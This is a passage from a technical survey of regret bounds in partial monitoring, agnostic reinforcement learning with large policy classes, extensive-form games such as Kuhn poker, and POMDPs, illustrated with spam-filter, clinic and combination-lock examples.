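A game is locally observable if the learner can always do this with signals from a and b alone. The delivered-mail game is locally observable. The inbox's loss is 1 lower than the spam folder's on a legitimate message and 1 higher on spam, so weights of −1 and +1 on the inbox's two signals give the difference. The label game at a price of 0.6 is only globally observable, because the same weights give the difference but apply to the signals from asking, which is not one of the two neighbours.

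When asking incurs a loss of ¼, the label game is locally observable because asking is one of the two actions in each pair of neighbours. When the loss is exactly ½, asking is best only at s = ½, where it ties with both guesses. Theorists call such an action degenerate. For games with degenerate actions, the definition of local observability also allows signals from any action whose losses are a weighted average of those of a and b. A loss of ½ is exactly the average of the two guesses' losses, so the game is still locally observable.

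### Four possible rates

The minimax regret of every game with finitely many actions and outcomes has one of four orders. Researchers call the corresponding games trivial, easy, hard and hopeless.

| Class | Condition | Minimax regret | Example | Order at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | no neighbours | 0 | label game, c = 0 | 0 |
| Easy | neighbours, locally observable | √T | delivered-mail game; label game, 0 < c ≤ ½ | 1,000 |
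| Hard | globally but not locally observable | T^(2/3) | label game, c > ½ | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | not globally observable | T | guessing without any feedback | 1,000,000 |

The label game has three actions at every price, so the number of policies can't explain why its regret jumps from √T to T^(2/3) when the price rises above ½.

The full classification took almost two decades to prove. In *Discrete Prediction Games with Arbitrary Feedback and Loss* (2001), Piccolboni and Schindelhauer identified the hopeless games and proved that all others allow regret of order T^(3/4) × √(ln T). In 2006, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Gábor Lugosi and Gilles Stoltz lowered this bound to T^(2/3) and showed that regret must be at least of this order in a version of the label game. Antos and colleagues then proved that every nontrivial game has regret of at least order √T, and classified almost all games with two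 outcomes.

*Minimax Regret of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games in Stochastic Environments* (Bartók, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) extended the classification to any finite number of outcomes when the outcomes are independent and random. In 2012, Dean Foster and Alexander Rakhlin found an algorithm for easy games against an adversary. They and three of the earlier researchers then published a nearly complete classification in *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013), including the T^(2/3) lower bound for all hard games without degenerate actions.

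Degenerate actions were the remaining difficulty, because they are never the only best action but can still be informative. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) handled them with a new algorithm and corrected errors in the earlier proofs. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019) removed a logarithmic factor in T from the upper bound for easy games. Classifying a new problem now only requires checking the observability conditions, as *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) does for rankings.

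### Why delivered mail is cheap to check

Suppose the share of spam is either ½ + Δ/2 or ½ − Δ/2, so the gap between the two folders is Δ. In the delivered-mail game, the filter can determine which by delivering about 1/Δ² messages to the inbox. If the spam folder is the better choice, each of these deliveries adds only Δ to the expected regret, or about 1/Δ in total. Testing the new treatment rule added the same amount to the clinic's regret, so the worst-case regret is again of order √T.

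Antos and colleagues point out that subtracting the same number from every loss in a column leaves the regret unchanged. We can therefore subtract the spam folder's loss in each column from the losses of both actions. The spam folder then always has loss 0, like a treatment with a known cure rate, and the filter can use an ordinary bandit algorithm.

The label game with a loss of ¼ for asking is easy for a similar reason. When the share of spam is close to ¼, the filter has to choose between delivering the message and asking for its label. Asking provides the evidence needed for this choice, and its expected loss is almost the same as that of delivering. When the share is close to ½, asking is already the best action.

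*Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019) uses this example to motivate its algorithm. Suppose exponential weights propose each folder with probability 0.3 and asking with probability 0.4. The two guesses contribute 0.3 to the expected loss, whatever the outcome. Moving their combined probability of 0.6 to asking reduces this contribution to 0.6 × ¼ = 0.15 and gives the filter more information. The algorithm therefore solves an optimisation problem in every round to find probabilities that make the estimates less noisy without adding much loss.

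### Why paid labels lead to T^(2/3)

Now let the price of a label be 1. Near s = ½, a guess loses about ½ on average, so asking costs about ½ more than guessing, however small the gap is. The filter still needs about 1/Δ² answers to identify the better folder. These add an amount of order 1/Δ² to the regret, while ignorance costs ΔT. The two are equal when

1/Δ² = ΔT, or Δ = T^(−1/3),

and both are then T^(2/3). For a million messages, the hardest gap is about 0.01, and detecting it takes about 10,000 checked messages. In the delivered-mail game, checking that many adds at most 100 to the expected regret. In the label game, it adds about 5,000.

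A filter could also spread its questions over time or stop early once the answers are clear, so a proof has to cover every possible strategy. Compare the environment with more spam, s = ½ + Δ/2, to the one with less spam, s = ½ − Δ/2. Let m be the expected number of questions the filter asks in the environment with more spam. Guesses produce the same empty signal in both environments, so only the questions contribute to the KL divergence between the two histories. Each contributes about 2Δ², for a total of 2Δ²m. By Pinsker's inequality, the expected number of messages that the filter sends to the spam folder differs between the environments by at most

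T√(2Δ²m/2) = ΔT√m.

In the environment with more spam, each delivery to the inbox costs Δ. In the one with less spam, each message in the spam folder costs Δ. The sum of the two regrets is therefore at least about

m/2 + ΔT − Δ²T√m.

The first term is what the filter loses by asking questions. The second is the sum of its losses if it had no evidence, and the third limits how much the answers can reduce those losses. The expression is smallest when √m = Δ²T, where it equals ΔT − Δ⁴T²/2. With Δ = 0.79 × T^(−1/3), this is about 0.595 × T^(2/3), and at least one of the two regrets is at least half of this. For a million messages, every filter therefore has a regret of at least about 2,970 in one of the two environments.

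A simple strategy comes close to this if the messages are independent. The filter asks about the first 3,000 messages, then always uses the folder that matches most of the answers. The strategy's regret is at most about 4,600 for any share of spam.

The proof for all hard games works the same way. Lattimore and Szepesvári take two neighbours that are not locally observable. The signals from these two actions can't reproduce the difference between their losses, so some shift in the outcome distribution changes which action is better without changing the distribution of those signals. The adversary chooses one of two outcome distributions, one on each side of the boundary between the two actions. To find out which, the learner must play another action whose expected loss is higher than either neighbour's by a fixed amount.

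### Identical signals and linear regret

Signals can carry information and still be useless for the decision. Suppose a filter can recognise advertisements but never learns whether the user wanted them:

| Action | Letter | Wanted advertisement | Unwanted advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Spam folder | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Signal for either action | "letter" | "advertisement" | "advertisement" |

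Choosing the inbox gives a loss 1 lower than choosing the spam folder when an advertisement is wanted, and 1 higher when it is unwanted. Any sum of weights on the signals has the same value in both cases, so it can't equal the difference in loss, which is −1 in one case and +1 in the other, and the game is not globally observable.

Regret must be linear because the filter cannot distinguish an environment where every message is a wanted advertisement from one where every message is an unwanted advertisement. It receives the word "advertisement" in every round of both, so its choices have the same distribution in both. If it delivers n messages to the inbox in expectation, its regret is T − n when the advertisements are wanted and n when they are unwanted. These add up to T, so one is at least T/2, or 500,000 for a million messages. No strategy has a lower worst-case regret than flipping a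 coin for each message, which has a regret of at most T/2 in every environment.

The proof needs no small gap and no KL divergence, because the divergence between the two histories is zero.

### A benchmark that the learner can reach

In hopeless games, the best action in hindsight is arguably an unfair benchmark. In 1999, Aldo Rustichini proposed using the lowest expected loss that a randomisation over the actions can guarantee across all outcome distributions that would produce the same signals as the actual outcomes. If every message is an advertisement, this benchmark is ½ per message, and a filter that flips a coin has no regret.

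*Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore, 2022) studies how this alternative regret grows. Earlier work had shown that it need not exceed order T^(2/3) in any finite game, so no finite game is hopeless by this measure. Lattimore constructed a nine-action game that falls outside the other three classes, with regret of order T^(4/7), up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of T. At a million rounds, T^(4/7) is about 2,700.

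In this game, the outcome distribution determines two numbers, u and v, and the learner can play optimally once it knows the sign of either. Two of the actions add a constant amount of regret per play, and using them the learner can estimate both numbers. Three other actions add less regret, about |u| + |v| per play, but provide information only about u.

The learner first plays every action about T^(4/7) times, which estimates u and v to within about T^(−2/7). If neither sign is clear, |u| and |v| must both be at most about T^(−2/7). The lower-regret actions then add about T^(−2/7) of regret per play, so the learner can play them T^(6/7) times with only another T^(4/7) of regret in total. This improves the accuracy for u to T^(−3/7). If the sign of u is still unclear, guessing it adds at most about T^(−3/7) of regret per round, or about T^(4/7) over all T rounds.

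Lattimore conjectured that the possible exponents, apart from 0 and ½, are 2/3, 4/7, 8/15 and so on, a sequence that approaches ½.

### What the four classes leave out

The classification describes how regret grows with T, and the constants can be large. For easy games without degenerate or duplicate actions, the optimisation algorithm of Lattimore and Szepesvári has a regret of at most

2mK^(3/2) × √(3T ln K),

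where m is now the largest number of different signals that any one action can produce. For the label game at a price of ¼, this is about 37,700 at a million messages. That is far more than the 4,600 for the hard label game with independent messages, although the bound for the easy game grows more slowly and holds against an adversary.

The number of possible signals can increase regret even when there are only two actions. Lattimore and Szepesvári give an example with 2F − 2 outcomes and F different signals. Action 1 loses 1 on odd-numbered outcomes and 0 on even-numbered ones, and action 2 does the opposite. A learner that plays action 2 can't distinguish outcome 1 from 2, 3 from 4, and so on. If it plays action 1, it can identify the first and last outcomes but can't distinguish 2 from 3, 4 from 5, and so on.

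Suppose the adversary moves a small probability from each odd-numbered outcome to the next even-numbered one. The signals for action 2 keep the same distribution, and those for action 1 change only in how often the first and last outcomes occur. The losses, however, change in all F − 1 pairs of outcomes. The adversary can therefore create a large gap that leaves little evidence. For long enough horizons, the regret is at least

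(F − 1)√T/45.

With 91 signals, this is 2√T. Even with only two policies, the constant in front of √T can be arbitrarily large, which a bound in terms of N and T alone would not show.

A real filter also reads each message before it acts. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which the learner sees such a context in every round and competes with the best action for each context. The rates √T and T^(2/3) also apply to these games. The lower bounds follow by embedding games without contexts. The upper bounds require the learner's class of models to contain the true relation between contexts and outcomes. If the class is finite, the error in estimating this relation grows only with the logarithm of the size of the class.

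One of their applications is a service that answers questions with either a cheap language model or an expensive one. Consulting the expensive model incurs a loss of 1, and a wrong answer from the cheap model incurs a larger loss, say 5. The service finds out whether the cheap model was right only if it also consults the expensive one. With these losses, it should consult the expensive model when the probability of a wrong answer exceeds one in five. Near this threshold, the expected loss from consulting it is hardly more than from using the cheap model's answer, so the game is easy for the same reason as the delivered-mail game.

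### Infinitely many outcomes

If the number of actions is finite but the number of outcomes is not, the four classes no longer cover every case. Lattimore proved that for every exponent p between ½ and 1, some game has a minimax regret of T^p, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of T. The exponent depends on how much regret the learner must accept per round to gain information. Let λ be the smallest power for which

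(expected regret in a round)^λ / (information gained in that round)

can stay bounded, even under the prior that is worst for the learner. (Strictly, λ is the limit of such powers.) The minimax regret then has the exponent 1 − 1/λ.

In the delivered-mail game, a round with regret of order Δ can provide information of order Δ², so λ = 2 and the exponent is ½. In the hard label game, the filter can keep its expected regret in a round at order Δ by asking with probability Δ. The expected information is then Δ × Δ² = Δ³, so λ = 3 and the exponent is 2/3.

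In a finite game that is globally observable, the weights in the definition are fixed numbers, so a gap of Δ must change the probability of some signal by at least a constant times Δ. With infinitely many outcomes, the change can be much smaller. If an action with constant regret per play provided only Δ⁴ of information each time, the learner would need about 1/Δ⁴ plays. Balancing the regret from those plays against ΔT would give regret of order T^(4/5), or about 63,000 over a million rounds.

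Lattimore's lower bound uses outcomes drawn independently from one fixed distribution. As in ordinary bandits, an adversary that varies the distribution over time can't increase the exponent.

The √T and T^(2/3) rates still hold in games with a linear structure. The adversary picks a list of d numbers in each round. Each action's loss is a fixed weighted sum of these numbers, and its signals are other weighted sums of them. Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi (2025), in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring*, prove upper bounds of order √T for locally observable games and T^(2/3) for those that are only globally observable. The constants depend on how well the signals align with the differences in loss that the learner needs to estimate. Bandits with feedback graphs are a special case of these games.

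In another special case, the learner picks two options in each round and incurs both losses, but sees only the difference between them. It never learns its total loss, yet the game is locally observable and has the √T rate.

Di Gennaro and colleagues also consider a bandit with blurred signals. When the learner plays an action, it sees a weighted average of that action's loss, with weight ε, and the average loss of all actions, with weight 1 − ε. The difference between two actions' signals is ε times the difference between their losses, so the game is locally observable for every positive ε. With ε = 0.01, the learner has to multiply the difference in signals by 100 to recover the difference in losses, which also magnifies any variation in the average loss from round to round. At ε = 0, every action gives the same signal and regret is linear.

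## Policies that act over many steps: when their number sets the difficulty

So far, each round has consisted of a single decision. Now suppose each patient visits the clinic H times. At each visit, the doctor sees the patient's condition, which is one of S states, and picks one of K treatments. The treatment influences the condition at the next visit. After the last visit, the clinic records whether the patient has recovered. This is a Markov decision process (MDP), and each patient is one episode. A policy prescribes a treatment for every state, and the state includes the visit number.

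*When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies how many episodes a learner needs to find a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best in a class Π of N policies. The learner is given only Π. It doesn't know how treatments change a patient's condition, and even the best policy in Π may be far from the best possible treatment plan.

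A lower bound on the number of episodes needed to find a near-optimal policy implies a lower bound on regret, because a learner with low regret can recommend a good policy. An upper bound gives a weaker guarantee on regret. If a learner uses C/ε² episodes to find a policy within ε of the best and then plays it for the rest of the T episodes, its regret is about C/ε² + εT. With the best choice of ε, this is of order C^(1/3) × T^(2/3), not √(CT).

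### Trying each policy, or acting at random

The clinic can try each policy on about 1/ε² patients and keep the one with the most recoveries. This takes about N/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, and makes no use of what the doctor sees during the visits.

Alternatively, the doctor can choose every treatment at random and estimate afterwards how well each policy would have done. With two treatments and ten visits, the random choices match a given policy's with probability 1/1,024. The clinic estimates that policy's recovery rate by counting each recovery in a matching episode as 1,024 and everything else as 0, then averaging over all patients. This is importance sampling, the same correction that Exp3 uses. Each episode's value has variance at most K^H, so about K^H × (ln N)/ε² episodes are enough to evaluate all N policies. N appears only in the logarithm because each episode helps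 evaluate every policy that would have made the same choices.

For a million policies and ten visits, acting at random takes about 14,000/ε² episodes, compared with 1,000,000/ε² for trying each policy. With 20 visits, K^H alone is about a million, so trying each policy takes fewer episodes. If there are few states, the learner can do better than either method by estimating what each treatment does in each state, which takes on the order of HSK/ε² episodes.

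### A tree in which each policy has its own leaf

No learner can improve much on the best of these three methods for every class. Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues showed in 2016 that some classes require at least on the order of

min{K^H, N, SK}/ε²

samples. The hard environment is a tree, shown here for three visits and two treatments, A and B:

```
visit 1                  s1
                    A /       \ B
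visit 2          s2              s3
              A /   \ B       A /   \ B
visit 3      s4      s5      s6      s7
           A / \ B A / \ B A / \ B A / \ B
leaf        1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8
```

A policy follows one path through the tree and ends at one leaf. Let Π contain eight policies, one for each leaf. The probability of recovery is 1/2 at seven of the leaves and slightly higher at the eighth. The learner can predict the states from its own choices, so they give no information about which leaf is best. Each episode therefore gives one random outcome for one policy, as in an eight-armed bandit. A larger tree with N policies ending at N different leaves embeds an N-armed bandit in the same way, so the √(NT) lower bound carries over.

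The seven states in the drawing allow 2⁷ = 128 policies, but these lead to only eight leaves. Adding the other 120 policies to Π would not make this problem harder. With all 128 in Π, the minimum in the lower bound is over K^H = 8, N = 128 and SK = 14, so it is still 8.

The tree grows quickly with the number of visits. With 20 visits and one policy per leaf, there are more than a million arms, and finding a policy within 0.1 of the best takes on the order of 100 million patients.

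### A million policies that are easy to compare

Suppose instead that each policy gives the standard drug at every visit, except in one particular state, where it orders surgery. With 20 visits and 50,000 possible conditions at each, the class contains a million such policies. K^H is also about a million and SK is two million, so judging by the lower bound above, the problem would seem very hard.

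But under any of these policies, a patient has surgery at most once, so there are only 21 possible sequences of treatments: surgery at one of the 20 visits, or no surgery. The clinic can pick one of these sequences at random for each patient, ignoring the patient's condition. To evaluate a policy, it then counts each recovery as 21 if the policy would have prescribed the same treatments, and as 0 otherwise. The variance of this estimate is at most 21 instead of a million, so about 21 × (ln N)/ε², or 290/ε², episodes are enough to evaluate all the policies. For ε = 0.1, that is 29,000 patients, compared with about 100 million for trying each policy. Jia and colleagues prove a bound of order H³/ε², up to logarithmic factors, that doesn't depend on N.

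### Spanning capacity

Jia and colleagues introduced the spanning capacity to distinguish such classes from the tree. In an environment without randomness, each policy produces a single trajectory, so the policies in Π together reach a certain number of different state-action pairs at each step. The spanning capacity C(Π) is the largest this number can be over all steps and all such environments. It depends only on the policies and never exceeds min{K^H, N, SK}.

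In the surgery class, the patient gets the drug at every visit on one trajectory. At each of the H visits, some policy can leave this trajectory by ordering surgery. That policy must then prescribe the drug at every later visit, so it can't branch again. The last visit therefore has at most H branches plus the original trajectory, which gives C(Π) = H + 1.

| Class, with two actions | Steps | Policies | Spanning capacity |
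|---|---|---|---|
| One policy per leaf of the tree | 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| Surgery in exactly one of a million states | 20 | 1,000,000 | 21 |
| Surgery in at most two of a million states | 20 | about 5 × 10¹¹ | 211 |
| Any policies for a single decision | 1 | any number | at most 2 |

The last row fits the earlier result for policies that share actions.

With a simulator, the spanning capacity determines how many samples a learner needs. A simulator lets the learner choose any state and action and see a random next state and reward. Jia and colleagues prove that the required number of samples is at least of order C(Π)/ε² and at most of order

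H × C(Π) × (ln N)/ε².

The lower bound comes from embedding a bandit, with one arm for each combination of state and action that the policies can reach.

For the upper bound, the learner builds one artificial patient at a time. It starts in a random first state, simulates one outcome of each treatment that some policy prescribes there, and continues from the resulting states. It keeps each outcome fixed, so the patient is an environment without randomness in which every policy in Π has a definite result. By the definition of spanning capacity, each patient requires at most H × C(Π) simulated outcomes. For the surgery class, that is at most 420, even though the full tree of treatments has more than a million leaves. The learner evaluates every policy by averaging its results over about (ln N)/ε² artificial patients.

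If the rewards are random but the transitions are deterministic, the same bounds hold without a simulator, because the learner can return to a state by repeating the actions that led there.

### Why a simulator helps

When transitions are random, a learner that can only run whole episodes may never see the same state twice. Jia and colleagues use this to construct policy classes that are hard to learn despite a small spanning capacity.

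Each episode has H steps and begins in one of 2^(2H) "combination locks", chosen at random. In a fraction ε of the locks, following the best policy at every step gives a reward with probability ¾, and a single deviation reduces this to ½. In all other locks, the probability is ½ whatever the learner does. The states don't show whether a lock belongs to the special fraction, or whether the learner has already deviated. With 100 steps, there are about 10⁶⁰ locks, so even after a billion episodes the learner has almost certainly never seen the same lock twice. With a simulator, it could try the same lock repeatedly.

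The learner could still compare policies across locks if one policy's episodes were informative about the others. But the policies in this class differ in so many states that an episode played with one is rarely an episode that another would have produced. For a whole number ℓ of at least 2, the class has about 1/ε^ℓ policies and a spanning capacity of at most order H^(4ℓ+2). The learner needs at least on the order of

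min{1/ε^ℓ, 2^(H/3)}

episodes. When the first term is smaller, this is about one episode per policy. With ℓ = 10, for instance, the number of episodes grows as 1/ε¹⁰ when ε is small and episodes are long enough, while the number of samples from a simulator grows only as 1/ε², up to logarithms.

### The sunflower condition

The surgery class was easy because a few test policies could stand in for a million others. Jia and colleagues generalise this with the sunflower condition. A sunflower consists of a core of k policies and, for each policy π in Π, a set of at most D special states. For any stretch of an episode that π could produce, either some core policy could also produce it, or it enters one of π's special states after its first step. In the surgery class, the 21 test policies form the core, and no special states are needed.

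The learner runs core policies at random and uses importance sampling to evaluate the stretches between special states. If π rarely reaches a special state, the learner can ignore that state with little error. If π reaches it often, the learner uses π to get there and then continues with random core policies. A small spanning capacity limits the number of states that need this treatment to about D × C(Π)/ε. The learner finally combines the stretches to estimate the value of each policy. In total, it needs at most about

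k² × (1/ε² + H × D⁶ × C(Π)/ε⁴) × ln N

episodes, up to further logarithmic factors. Both conditions matter, since neither a small spanning capacity nor a small sunflower is enough by itself. Jia and colleagues leave open whether learning by interaction requires the sunflower condition or something weaker.

### Easier environments and better starting points

Spanning capacity describes the worst environment for a policy class, and a real clinic may be easier. In the thesis *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, which includes the results of Jia and colleagues, Li (2025) asks whether a learner can take advantage of an easier environment.

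Coverability is one measure of how easy an environment is to explore. Each state-action pair at a given step has a highest probability with which any policy in Π reaches it. Coverability is the sum of these probabilities over all pairs at a step, taken at the step where the sum is largest. If treatments had no effect on patients' conditions, coverability would be at most K, however many states there were. The maximum coverability over all environments equals the spanning capacity.

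Li proves that low coverability doesn't help in general. In one construction, coverability is constant and the spanning capacity is exponential in H, yet every learner needs a number of samples that grows with the spanning capacity, even with a simulator. Earlier work had shown that low coverability can help a learner that also has a suitable class of candidate value functions, which predict the future reward from each state.

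The thesis also considers learners that can start episodes from a supplied distribution of states that covers the environment well. Li shows that, in general, no algorithm can learn efficiently with this access alone. If the learner can also return to any state it has already seen, a new algorithm succeeds in environments where a few underlying states generate a much larger set of observations. The number of episodes then depends on how well the supplied distribution covers the environment, not on the spanning capacity.

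Expert advice has a similar limitation. When the learner can ask how much reward an optimal expert would still collect after a given action, the number of episodes it needs grows only with ln N, K and H, provided the expert's policy belongs to Π. If that policy is not in Π, the learner may again need a number of episodes proportional to the spanning capacity.

### When one policy's data evaluate another

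The structure of a problem can also make the results of one policy informative about others. For example, a shop orders q newspapers each morning, and customers want D of them. The shop sees only its sales, which are the smaller of q and D. If it orders ten and sells eight, or even all ten, it knows that an order of seven would have sold out. But if it orders seven and sells out, it doesn't know how many it would have sold with an order of ten.

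The shop can't observe the cost of lost sales, because it doesn't know how many more customers came after it sold out. But the part of the cost that is proportional to demand is the same for every order size. Subtracting that part doesn't change how the policies compare, as in the spam-filter games, and the shop can calculate the rest from its sales.

*Reinforcement Learning in MDPs with Information-Ordered Policies* (Zhang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) calls such a relation an information order. Its width w is the smallest number such that every subset of policies can be evaluated by running at most w of its members. For the newspapers, w = 1, because running the policy with the largest order in any subset is enough to evaluate the rest. If no policy is informative about any other, w = N.

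The definition covers every subset because the learner gradually discards bad policies. In Kocák and Carpentier's hub example, one bad policy, the hub, reveals the losses of 1,000 others. The width is 1,000 because a learner that has discarded the hub must test each remaining policy separately.

Zhang and colleagues consider one long run of T periods instead of separate episodes. Let B bound how much the starting state can affect total cost in the long run. In each phase, the algorithm plays w policies that can evaluate all the remaining ones, each for m periods. It then discards those that are clearly worse than the best. The survivors have gaps of at most about B√((ln N)/m), so playing w of them for another m periods adds about Bw√(m ln N) to the regret. The final phase dominates, and in it wm is comparable to T. The total is therefore of order

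B√(wT ln N),

up to further logarithmic factors. With 1,000 order sizes, a million periods and B = 1, this is about 2,600, compared with 31,600 for √(NT). For continuous classes with d parameters, d replaces ln N, and a lower bound of order √(BwdT) for long horizons shows that the dependence on w is right.

The approach also works when orders arrive after a delay. Under a common inventory rule, each order brings the current stock plus outstanding orders up to a fixed level. Zhang and colleagues prove that data from a higher level are enough to calculate what every lower level would have cost, so the width is again one. The regret bound of order √T doesn't require the cost to be convex in the level.

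In other problems, data from one policy can be used to evaluate another only approximately, as if the learner had just a fraction α of the data. The regret bound then grows by a factor of 1/√α. For a shop with two suppliers, the bound is of order √T, compared with T^(2/3) for existing algorithms. The guaranteed value of α falls exponentially with the delivery time, but the algorithm converged quickly in simulations.

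### Routes that share roads

A driver crosses a city in 20 stages and chooses between two roads at each. This gives 2²⁰ (about a million) routes but only 40 roads. An adversary sets the delay on every road each day, and the driver sees only the total delay of the chosen route.

*Efficient Near-Optimal Algorithm for Online Shortest Paths in Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Maiti, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives an efficient algorithm for this problem. With E roads and N routes, its regret is of order √(ET ln N), up to logarithmic factors in E. For the 20 stages and a million days, this is about 23,500 if the total delay lies between −1 and 1. Treating the routes as unrelated arms would give √(NT), more than a million. The worst-case lower bound for networks with at most E roads and N routes is √(ET × (ln N)/(ln E)), so no learner can do much better.

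The improvement comes from roads that many routes share. A tree with a million leaves has about two million branches, and the last branch on each path belongs to that path alone, so the bound for networks gives no advantage over √(NT).

### Card games with hidden cards

In Kuhn poker, two players each put one chip into the pot and receive one of three cards: a jack, a queen or a king. The first player checks or bets another chip. After a bet, the second player calls or folds. After a check, the second player either checks, which ends the hand, or bets, and the first player then calls or folds.

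An information set is a group of situations that a player can't tell apart. When the first player holds a queen and has to act, the opponent may have a jack or a king, and both cases belong to the same information set. The first player has two information sets for each of the three cards, one at the start and one after checking and facing a bet, so six in total. With two actions in each, the first player has 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies.

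Some of these always lead to the same play, because a player who bets at once never has to respond to a bet. To count only the strategies that differ in play, Pasteris, Savani and Turocy (2026), in *Differential Privacy in the Extensive-Form Bandit Problem*, multiply the counts for the information sets that can follow an action, then add the results for all actions in an information set. For each card, betting gives one possibility and checking gives two, so the three cards give 3³ = 27 different strategies.

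The learner plays T hands and sees only its own information sets, actions and rewards. Suppose it has perfect recall, meaning it remembers everything it has seen and done in the current hand. *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves that with X information sets and K actions in each, the learner can keep its regret to at most order √(H³XKT), up to logarithms, and that its worst-case regret is at least of order √(XKT).

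The number of hidden cards doesn't appear in these bounds because the learner never has to work out what the opponent holds. Suppose the learner has a queen, checks with probability 0.8, and then calls a bet with probability 0.5. If it checks, calls and loses, the usual correction divides the loss by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The probability of receiving a queen and the probability that the opponent bets after a check don't depend on the learner's strategy, so the correction leaves them out. Because the learner has perfect recall, each information set has only one sequence of its earlier choices to correct for. Methods that estimate the whole game, including the cards the learner can't see, have bounds that grow with the number of underlying states.

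The lower bound is easiest to see in games with a single decision. Suppose the learner receives one of X cards each round and has to find the best of K actions for each card. Like the clinic's two age groups, the cards are separate bandits, with about T/X rounds each, so the regret is of order X × √(KT/X) = √(XKT). There are K^X strategies, but their number again affects regret only through its logarithm, which is proportional to X.

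Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2022) sharpened these bounds in *Adapting to game trees in zero-sum imperfect information games*. Let M be the number of actions summed over all the learner's information sets. Their algorithm has regret of order √(HMT), up to logarithms, if the learner knows beforehand which information sets can follow which actions. Their lower bound is of the same order when the number of actions can vary between information sets, and of order √(MT) when it is fixed. The larger lower bound comes from a game in which the learner's first action determines a reward that it then receives H times.

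For Kuhn poker and a version with 52 different cards, the figures for the first player over a million hands are as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| | 3 cards | 52 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Information sets, X | 6 | 104 |
| Actions in total, M | 12 | 208 |
| Different strategies, N | 27 | about 6 × 10²⁴ |
| √(NT) | 5,200 | more than T |
| √(HMT), with H = 2 | 4,900 | 20,400 |

In Kuhn poker with three cards, it hardly matters whether the learner uses the structure of the game. With 52 cards, the learner could never try every strategy, but by using the structure it needs to learn only 208 numbers. The lower bounds are for the hardest game of a given size, so Kuhn poker may be easier.

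If both players use such an algorithm, their average strategies approach an equilibrium in which neither could gain more than ε by changing strategy. This takes on the order of H(M₁ + M₂)/ε² hands, where M₁ and M₂ are the players' total numbers of actions. For Kuhn poker and ε = 0.01, that is about 480,000 hands if payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

The best strategy may also change during play, for example because the opponent adopts a new style. Pasteris, Savani and Turocy (2026), in *Tracking the Best Strategy in an Extensive-Form Game*, compare the learner with a sequence of strategies that has V phases. A learner that knows V in advance can keep its regret to order √(VHMT), up to logarithmic factors. With ten phases, the bound is about three times as large as for a single fixed strategy.

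Regret that grows with the number of information sets is low only if that number is small. A player with perfect recall has a separate information set for every distinguishable history, and the number of histories can grow exponentially with the length of the game. Bai and colleagues prove their lower bound with a game of this kind, in which X is of order K^(H−1). XK is then of order K^H, and the game is again the tree, with one bandit arm for each leaf.

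## Hidden states: when observations do not identify the situation

The bounds for card games treat every history as a separate situation, but a learner can sometimes do much better if only a few hidden states underlie the histories.

Suppose a patient's infection is either active or dormant. At each visit, a test comes out positive with probability 0.7 if the infection is active and 0.3 if it is dormant. The doctor sees only the test results and chooses between two drugs, which may affect the infection. This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In general, a POMDP has S hidden states, and at each step the current state produces one of O observations at random. Theorists usually let the reward depend only on the observations, so that it provides no extra information about the state.

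### Why policies need a memory

The best policy in an MDP can depend on the current state alone, but in a POMDP it generally has to use the whole history. Suppose half of all infections are active and none changes before treatment. After a single positive test, the probability that the infection is active is 70 per cent. If five negative tests came before the positive one, the probability is only 3 per cent. A policy that uses only the latest test has to treat both patients alike.

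There are many more policies when actions can depend on past observations. There are O^h possible sequences of observations up to step h, and a policy needs an action for each. With two observations, two actions and 20 visits, a policy specifies about two million actions, and there are 2^2,097,150 policies. An MDP with two states and the same actions and length has 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. With 2^2,097,150 policies, even the full-information rate √(T ln N) exceeds T at a million episodes, so it gives no useful guarantee there. Whether having this many policies makes learning hard depends on what the observations reveal about the hidden state.

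### The hidden combination lock

Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, construct a hard POMDP with two states per step, "good" and "bad". The episode starts in the good state. At each of the H steps, one of the K actions is correct and keeps the agent in the good state. Any other action moves it to the bad state, where it stays for the rest of the episode. Both states produce the same observation, which reveals only the step number. At the end, the reward is 1 with probability ½ + ε if every action was correct, and with probability ½ otherwise.

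A policy for this lock is simply a sequence of H actions. A sequence with one wrong action gives the same rewards as a sequence with 20 wrong ones, so the learner can't approach the correct sequence step by step. Each of the K^H sequences is a separate arm, and the lock is the N-armed bandit from the proof of the √(NT) bound, with N = K^H. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' proof shows that for ε up to 0.35, a learner needs at least about

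K^H/(72ε²)

episodes to find the correct sequence with probability above 2/3. For 20 binary actions and ε = 0.1, that is about 1.5 million episodes.

With 1,048,576 sequences of 20 binary actions and a million episodes, N exceeds T, so regret is proportional to T. At a gap of ¼, the proof for N policies shows that regret is at least 184,000, compared with 250,000 for a learner that never plays the correct sequence. The lock remains hard without noise. If the correct sequence always gives a reward of 1 and all others give 0, a learner can do no better than to try a new sequence in every episode until it finds the correct one. Its regret, averaged over all possible correct sequences, is about 523,000.

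If the learner could see the state in this noiseless lock, it would notice a wrong action immediately and know that the other action was correct, so at most 20 episodes would end in failure. The tree of treatments also had K^H arms, but it needed about K^H visible states to distinguish them. The lock has only 2H states, or 40 in the example.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also consider two changes that might help the learner. The first restricts it to policies that use only the current observation. This does not make the problem easier, because every sequence of actions is such a policy. The second gives the learner K^H candidate functions for predicting future reward from the history, one of which is correct. Each function corresponds to one sequence of actions, so the learner must still search among K^H sequences.

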